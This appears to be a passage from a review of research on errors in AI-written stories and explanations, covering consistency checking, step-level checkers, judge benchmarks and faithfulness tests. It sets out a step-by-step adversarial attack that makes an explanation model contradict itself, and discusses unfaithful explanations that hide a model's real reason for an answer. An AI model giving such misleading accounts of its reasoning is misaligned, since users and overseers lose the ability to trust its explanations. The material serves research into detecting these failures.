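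Wrong entries can do more damage than missing ones. In a horror story that Wan and Chen examined, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the first chapter, but the fifth calls him Bishop Haldane. NSTAgent recorded the new name, and later chapters kept using it. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in the rolling-summary version, which never changed the bishop's name. NSTAgent does not compare new entries with earlier chapters, and Wan and Chen propose adding a step to do this.

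Training may also improve the entries. Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a reward that depended half on the accuracy of its updates and half on the chapter's consistency and quality. Reported contradictions fell by 22 per cent, but the model was trained only once and tested on only 20 prompts.

Deliberate changes in a story are harder to handle because they can look like errors. The auditor in the interactive tests is instructed not to treat everything a character says as fact, which should keep it from flagging bluffs like Halvor's. It has no such safeguard for flashbacks, and Ma and colleagues limit their tests to stories told in chronological order.

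Their example from *Alien* shows how uncertain these judgments can be. According to the ledger, Dallas is on the bridge and has ordered Ripley to report her location over the intercom. The narrator then puts him in a doorway and adds, "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." Ma and colleagues count this as an error because nothing explains how he got there. But the narrator draws attention to the change, and horror stories often build suspense by having someone turn up where he shouldn't be. The explanation might have come on the next turn, but the test ends at the first confirmed conflict. A checker could instead record Dallas's move as unexplained and report an error only if the story never accounts for it.

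## Errors in explanations

A record of earlier statements can reveal later mistakes in a story, but in an explanation it may only preserve an error, such as the claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon.

An explanation can be false about the world, contradict another explanation by the same model, or be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a false explanation, in which a model justifies its answer with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) illustrates contradiction with a hypothetical model that answers two questions about one photograph. The model says that the photograph shows an animal, because there is a dog in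 the image, and that it doesn't show a husky, because there is no dog in the image.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) recounts how neural networks learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often, but only because doctors knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. Suppose a network rates a patient as low-risk because she has asthma, then explains the rating by her age and steady breathing. Even if those details are accurate, the explanation would be unfaithful because it omits the actual reason for the rating.

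If two explanations contradict each other, at least one is false, so a checker can detect an error without knowing which one is wrong. Testing for contradictions is attractive because it doesn't require a complete record of the world.

### Making a model contradict itself

Camburu and colleagues attacked an entailment model that also writes a sentence to justify its verdict. It had learned from about 570,000 pairs of sentences with explanations by people. In one test pair, the first sentence describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair, and the second places a guy outside in the snow. The model correctly decided that the first implies the second, and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." The attack looks for a different second sentence that makes the model write the opposite:

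1. **Train a reverse model.** This model takes the first sentence and an explanation, and writes a second sentence that might have led to that explanation. In testing, it recovered the exact original sentence 33 per cent of the time.
2. **Contradict the explanation.** A program deletes "not", or rewrites the explanation in a pattern typical of a different verdict. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep", which is bad English but does contradict the original. Here the program needs "Snowboarding is not done outside."
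3. **Find an input.** The reverse model takes the snowboarding sentence and the contradictory statement, and writes "The guy is outside."
4. **Run the original model again.** It now decides that the two sentences contradict each other, and explains, "Snowboarding is not done outside."
5. **Compare.** The program counts a contradiction only if the new explanation matches a statement from step 2 word for word.

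The attack found 1,044 contradictions on a test set of 9,824 sentence pairs. Only 540 were distinct, because different inputs often produced the same two explanations. Camburu and colleagues read 100 of these and judged 82 per cent of the invented inputs realistic. Most of the rest had a repeated word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Applying the 82 per cent rate to all 540 gives about 443 distinct contradictions with realistic inputs, or 4.5 for every 100 test pairs.

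The true number of contradictions is probably higher, since the program misses any that are phrased in different words. But the researchers also searched by hand in three separate experiments and found none. A user who tried the model for an afternoon might well conclude that it was consistent.

A contradiction doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. In the photograph example, the model might have detected the dog when answering one question and missed it when answering the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's vision. If it detected the dog both times, at least one explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues don't try to distinguish these cases. In their snowboarding model, however, a separate network chose the verdict from the explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding probably caused the wrong verdict.

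### A faster attack and a partial remedy

Jang and colleagues improved the second step with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Their program adds or removes "not", replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one, such as "plant" for "human". The database had some bad entries, including one that treated "man" as an opposite of "person". The researchers read 3,000 of the detected contradictions to find such entries and listed eight to ignore.

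They compared the two attacks on WT5, a text model with 220 million parameters, using the same kind of sentence pairs and a set of everyday multiple-choice questions.

| Attack and test | Time | Contradictions found | Statements tried | Test cases with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, sentence pairs | 10 days | 384 | 24 million | 2.19% |
| With ConceptNet, sentence pairs | 40 minutes | 1,494 | 88,000 | 12.88% |
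| Original, everyday questions | 2.5 days | 5 | 5 million | 0.32% |
| With ConceptNet, everyday questions | 5 minutes | 13 | 11,000 | 0.95% |

The newer attack found more contradictions in far fewer attempts. The measured rates depend heavily on the attack used. The same model, WT5, appeared almost six times as inconsistent on the sentence pairs under the newer attack.

Jang and colleagues then asked whether models that write better explanations contradict themselves less. Three crowd workers judged whether each explanation justified its answer, choosing no (0), weak no (1/3), weak yes (2/3) or yes (1). The last column of the next table gives results after a remedy described below.

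| Model and test | Explanation quality | Cases with a contradiction | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILE, sentence pairs | 0.80 | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5, sentence pairs | 0.76 | 12.88% | 11.45% |
| CAGE, everyday questions | 0.43 | 0.42% | 0.11% |
| WT5, everyday questions | 0.55 | 0.95% | 0.84% |

On the everyday questions, WT5 wrote better explanations than CAGE but contradicted itself more than twice as often. Jang and colleagues conclude that better explanations are not necessarily more consistent. That is reasonable, but the comparison is based on only about 20 contradictions, and on the sentence pairs the model with the better explanations was also more consistent.

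The remedy gives the model relevant facts before it answers. A program finds the people and things in the input, looks up ConceptNet's facts about each, and scores every fact:

score = weight in ConceptNet × (all facts found / facts found with the same relation)

Suppose the program finds ten facts, each with a weight of 1. Eight have the form "is related to" and two have the form "is a". The "is a" facts each score 10/2 = 5 and the others 10/8 = 1.25, so the formula gives a higher score to the rarer relation, which is usually more informative. The program adds the highest-scoring fact for each thing to the input as an ordinary sentence.

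For a picture of a man riding his dirt bike through the air in the desert, the method supplied the model with the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, and its explanation no longer contradicted this. The method also supplied a fact about "desert" in the sense of leaving, which was unhelpful but evidently harmless.

The remedy stopped 58 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded, but the overall improvement was smaller, partly because about 20 per cent of the contradictions in the repaired models were new. For WT5 on sentence pairs, the share of cases with a contradiction fell by only about a ninth. A stopped attack means only that the program did not find a contradiction this time.

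### Stories written to explain

Models can also explain something by telling a story about it, and these stories can contain the same implausible events as ordinary fiction. In *Rule or Story, Which is a Better Commonsense Expression*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models answer questions from 28 commonsense test sets. Before answering, a model wrote five short stories in which a woman named Jane recalls a relevant experience. For a question about where adults use glue sticks, ChatGPT wrote about Jane gluing charts to a presentation board in her office, and an office is the right answer.

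The researchers then selected questions that Vicuna, a small open model, answered correctly without stories but incorrectly with them. They took ten such questions from each set, except for one set that had only eight, and classified all 1,390 stories by hand.

| What was wrong | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| The story drifted away from the question | 34.0% |
| The scene was uncommon or incorrect | 26.6% |
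| The story was sound, but Vicuna still answered wrongly | 18.6% |
| The story fitted none of the answer options | 16.2% |
| The story emphasized a wrong option | 4.6% |

Bian and colleagues attribute many of the implausible scenes to wrong answer options. Vicuna had access to all the options while it wrote, including "kitchen drawer" for the glue-stick question. A model that uses that option as a cue has to describe an adult using a glue stick in a drawer.

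The researchers deliberately chose questions where the stories had made the answer worse, so these percentages aren't error rates. In a broader sample of 2,800 stories per model, ChatGPT judged 98.8 per cent of Vicuna's stories and 99.4 per cent of its own to agree with common sense. Bian and colleagues warn against taking these figures as absolute. ChatGPT's judgements are also doubtful because it wrote some of the stories.

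Most of Vicuna's mistakes on two true-or-false test sets were false statements that it labelled true (69 per cent on one set and 90 per cent on the other). The stories behind these mistakes also had lower plausibility scores from Vera. Bian and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down negative facts, such as that nobody sews with a stapler, so the model has few examples to learn from. Such facts are also hard to express in a story, because it is much easier to write a scene in which somebody sews with a stapler than one which shows that nobody does.

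Bian and colleagues also used Vera's scores to help filter the stories. They trained Vicuna on stories that had corrected a wrong answer and scored well for plausibility and relevance. Vicuna's accuracy rose from 52.0 to at most 53.3 per cent on the test sets used for training. On the other test sets, it rose by 0.3 points after one round and then fell below its starting level.

### Teaching law with stories

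A false explanation matters more when the reader is trying to learn from it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write stories to illustrate 101 legal doctrines from the opening paragraph of each doctrine's Wikipedia article. Three raters with a background in law scored each story from 1 to 5. GPT-4's stories averaged 4.56 for factual accuracy. On a sample of 20 doctrines, GPT-3.5 averaged 4.12 and Llama 2 averaged 4.10, and eight of Llama 2's outputs were simplified definitions rather than stories.

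An average rating of 4.56 is high, but it doesn't show how many stories contained a legal error. One story in ten could misstate its doctrine without lowering the average much. Jiang and colleagues decided, based on the ratings, that the stories needed no further expert review before learners saw them.

Two people with law degrees, or well on the way to one, reviewed the multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote to test understanding, three for each of 20 legal doctrines. One suggested changes to six questions and the other to two, and both approved all the rewritten versions. Raters had earlier found no problem with 75 to 83 per cent of GPT-4's questions for these doctrines, depending on the type of question.

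In an experiment with 136 people and ten doctrines, one group read only the definitions and the other also read the stories. Among non-native English speakers, the stories raised the share of correct predictions about how a doctrine would apply from 72 to 82 per cent, and the share of correct answers about a doctrine's limits from 69 to 85 per cent. The stories made no significant difference for native speakers.

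This test could not easily expose a story that misstated a doctrine, because GPT-4 wrote the questions from both the definition and the story. Learners who repeated the story's mistake could have been marked correct. The two reviewers provided some protection, since each answered half the questions using only the definition, and their answers agreed closely with GPT-4's. Reviewing a doctrine, its story and its questions took about six and a half minutes, while the experts estimated that writing the same material from scratch would take at least half an hour. Checking every story would therefore still have saved most of the time.

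### Checking one step at a time

Many explanations are chains of reasoning, which a checker can examine step by step. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Shelley, from Virginia, is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish" until Tuesday. GPT-3 was asked whether she would be near the Pacific that weekend, and it answered no. It correctly stated that Virginia is on the East Coast but then wrote that the market could be anywhere in the world, although most Americans would probably recognize the city as Seattle.

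Golovneva and colleagues sort reasoning errors into nine types. Five of them, namely commonsense, factuality, hallucination, arithmetic and missing steps, concern what the reasoning says or leaves out. "Coherency" covers steps that contradict each other, and the other types are grammar, repetition and redundancy. ROSCOE scores a chain with 18 measures, each from 0 for failure to 1 for perfect. One of them tests how well the steps match the problem:

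match of one step = (1 + highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the problem) / 2

The measure is the average over all the steps. If three steps have highest similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their matches are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, and the chain scores 0.80. Another measure uses an entailment model to look for contradictions:

self-consistency = 1 − highest contradiction probability for any two steps

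If the three pairs of steps in a chain have contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90, the chain scores 0.10, which is one minus the highest. Golovneva and colleagues use the highest value rather than the average because one contradiction is enough to ruin an argument. But a chain of 20 steps has 190 pairs, and one confident false alarm among them brings the score close to zero. Entailment models had the same problem with short stories.

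The matching score measures how closely a step resembles the problem, so a step that copies "five apples" as "six apples" would probably still score well. ROSCOE's score for missing common sense needs a reference solution to compare with, so it can't check an explanation of something new.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models for *ProcessBench*, a benchmark that tests whether the first wrong step in a solution can be found. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each, and a solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of them agreed. They failed to agree on about 30 per cent of the solutions, even though they had reference answers.

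One problem is to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, since cosines repeat every 360°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), although the cosines of 30° and 150°, for example, have opposite signs. This leads to 28° instead of the correct 152°. A checker gets credit only for picking the step with the false identity, because later steps can follow logically from a wrong premise. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of olympiad solutions by leading models, is stricter and also counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong.

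ProcessBench's score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything scores 0. Scores in the table range from 0 to 100. The bottom row shows a checker from November 2026.

| Checker | Average | School problems | MATH competition problems | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specially trained checker in 2024 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
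| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 75.8 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its checker both its verdicts on the earlier steps and the steps still to come. The later steps help because a model may abandon an idea after finding a problem with it, and a checker without those steps may mark the abandoned idea as the first error. In the paper's tests, including the later steps cut the share of errors that the checker placed at the wrong step from 37.6 to 15.7 per cent.

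GPRM scored higher than other small checkers but well below o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of 2026, which would very probably beat both.

*CatchBench* (2026) tested newer models on a related task. Each model read the record of an AI agent's failed attempt and had to name the step that caused the failure. GPT-5.5 was right 45 per cent of the time, and repeated runs with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45 and 50 per cent. These figures may understate how well the same models would check an argument, because agent records are messier than written explanations and the test cut each step to 1,500 characters.

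Strong AI judges also disagree about whether individual steps are correct. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each assessed more than 60,000 steps from solutions to a mathematics competition. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2 per cent as wrong and Claude marked 10.1 per cent. GPT-5-mini also rejected nearly every step that Claude rejected. The paper treats Claude as the stronger judge and GPT-5-mini's extra marks as false alarms. That is plausible, but the overlap doesn't prove it, because Claude may have missed some of the errors.

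### Errors that judges let through

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReaLMistake, a benchmark that tests whether judge models can find mistakes in answers more varied than mathematical proofs. It contains 900 responses that GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote for three tasks: inventing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question rests on a false premise. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours marking the errors, which occurred naturally rather than being planted.

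The table gives results for GPT-4's responses, about 62 per cent of which contained an error. The GPT-4 judge is a later version than the one that wrote the responses.

| Task | GPT-4: precision | GPT-4: recall | Claude 3 Opus: precision | Claude 3 Opus: recall | Experts: precision | Experts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing problems | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Checking claims | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
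| False premises | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

GPT-4 was usually right when it reported an error, but on two of the tasks it missed the errors in seven out of eight flawed answers. GPT-4-turbo also seldom reported plot holes in long stories. Kamoi and colleagues point out that many of the judges had a lower F1 than random guessing. Unlike random guessing, a judge that seldom reports an error but is nearly always right when it does still has some use. But when such a judge reports no error, that is no reason to trust the explanation.

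Small changes to the instructions affected the weaker judges. Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts raised average recall across all twelve models by 16 or 27 points, depending on the wording of the question, but made little difference to the strongest models. Taking several answers from one judge, polling several judges, or supplying a checklist didn't improve detection.

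Kamoi and colleagues read the judge models' explanations and found that the open models often gave faulty reasoning even when their verdict was correct. To catch such cases, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) tests whether the error a model describes is the one an expert found, much as FlawedFictions tests whether a model can locate a plot hole.

These judges are long out of date, and current models would surely catch more errors. But newer tests would do well to keep the benchmark's use of tasks with definite answers, which two people can check in about six minutes each. With such tasks, a missed error is more likely to be the judge's mistake than a matter of opinion.

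### Explanations that hide the real reason

All these methods examine only what an explanation states, so they can't establish whether it faithfully describes the process that produced the answer. For the pneumonia patient rated low-risk, a doctor could confirm her age and steady breathing, an entailment model would find no contradiction, and a step-by-step checker might approve the whole argument. None of these checks would reveal that the network had relied on her asthma.

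A solution with a correct final answer can still contain errors. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, experts found a faulty step in 3.5 per cent of those for school problems and 51.8 per cent of those for the hardest set. Some of these faults were probably harmless, since Zheng and colleagues also counted missing justifications as errors. In others, two mistakes may have cancelled out. A model can also recall or guess an answer and then write steps that don't really lead to it, and the finished solution looks the same in each case.

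The opposite mismatch appeared in the stories about Jane. In 18.6 per cent of the 1,390 stories, the scene was accurate and relevant, but Vicuna still gave the wrong answer after reading it. Each question came with five stories, so the other four may have misled it. Even so, a model may not use a sound explanation it is given.

One way to make the answer depend on the explanation is to have a separate network choose the answer from the explanation alone, as in the design that Camburu and colleagues attacked. But this doesn't reveal why the model wrote that explanation. When it wrote that snowboarding is not done outside, its input described the same snowboarder as before.

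Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the pneumonia network puts the patient's risk of death at 4 per cent. If a researcher deletes only the asthma from her record and the predicted risk rises to 11 per cent, asthma affected the prediction, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete at best. The researcher has to suspect asthma before thinking of this test. A network can also rely on a combination of details, so that deleting any one changes nothing.

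Camburu's thesis takes another approach to testing explanations that pick out the most important words in an input. It uses a type of model whose decision process is partly known, so a researcher can compare an explanation with what the model did. The thesis applies these tests to three popular explanation methods on a task of judging the sentiment of text. Failing a test shows that a method is faulty, but a method that passes may still fail on a large language model, where researchers have no known decision process to compare the explanation with.
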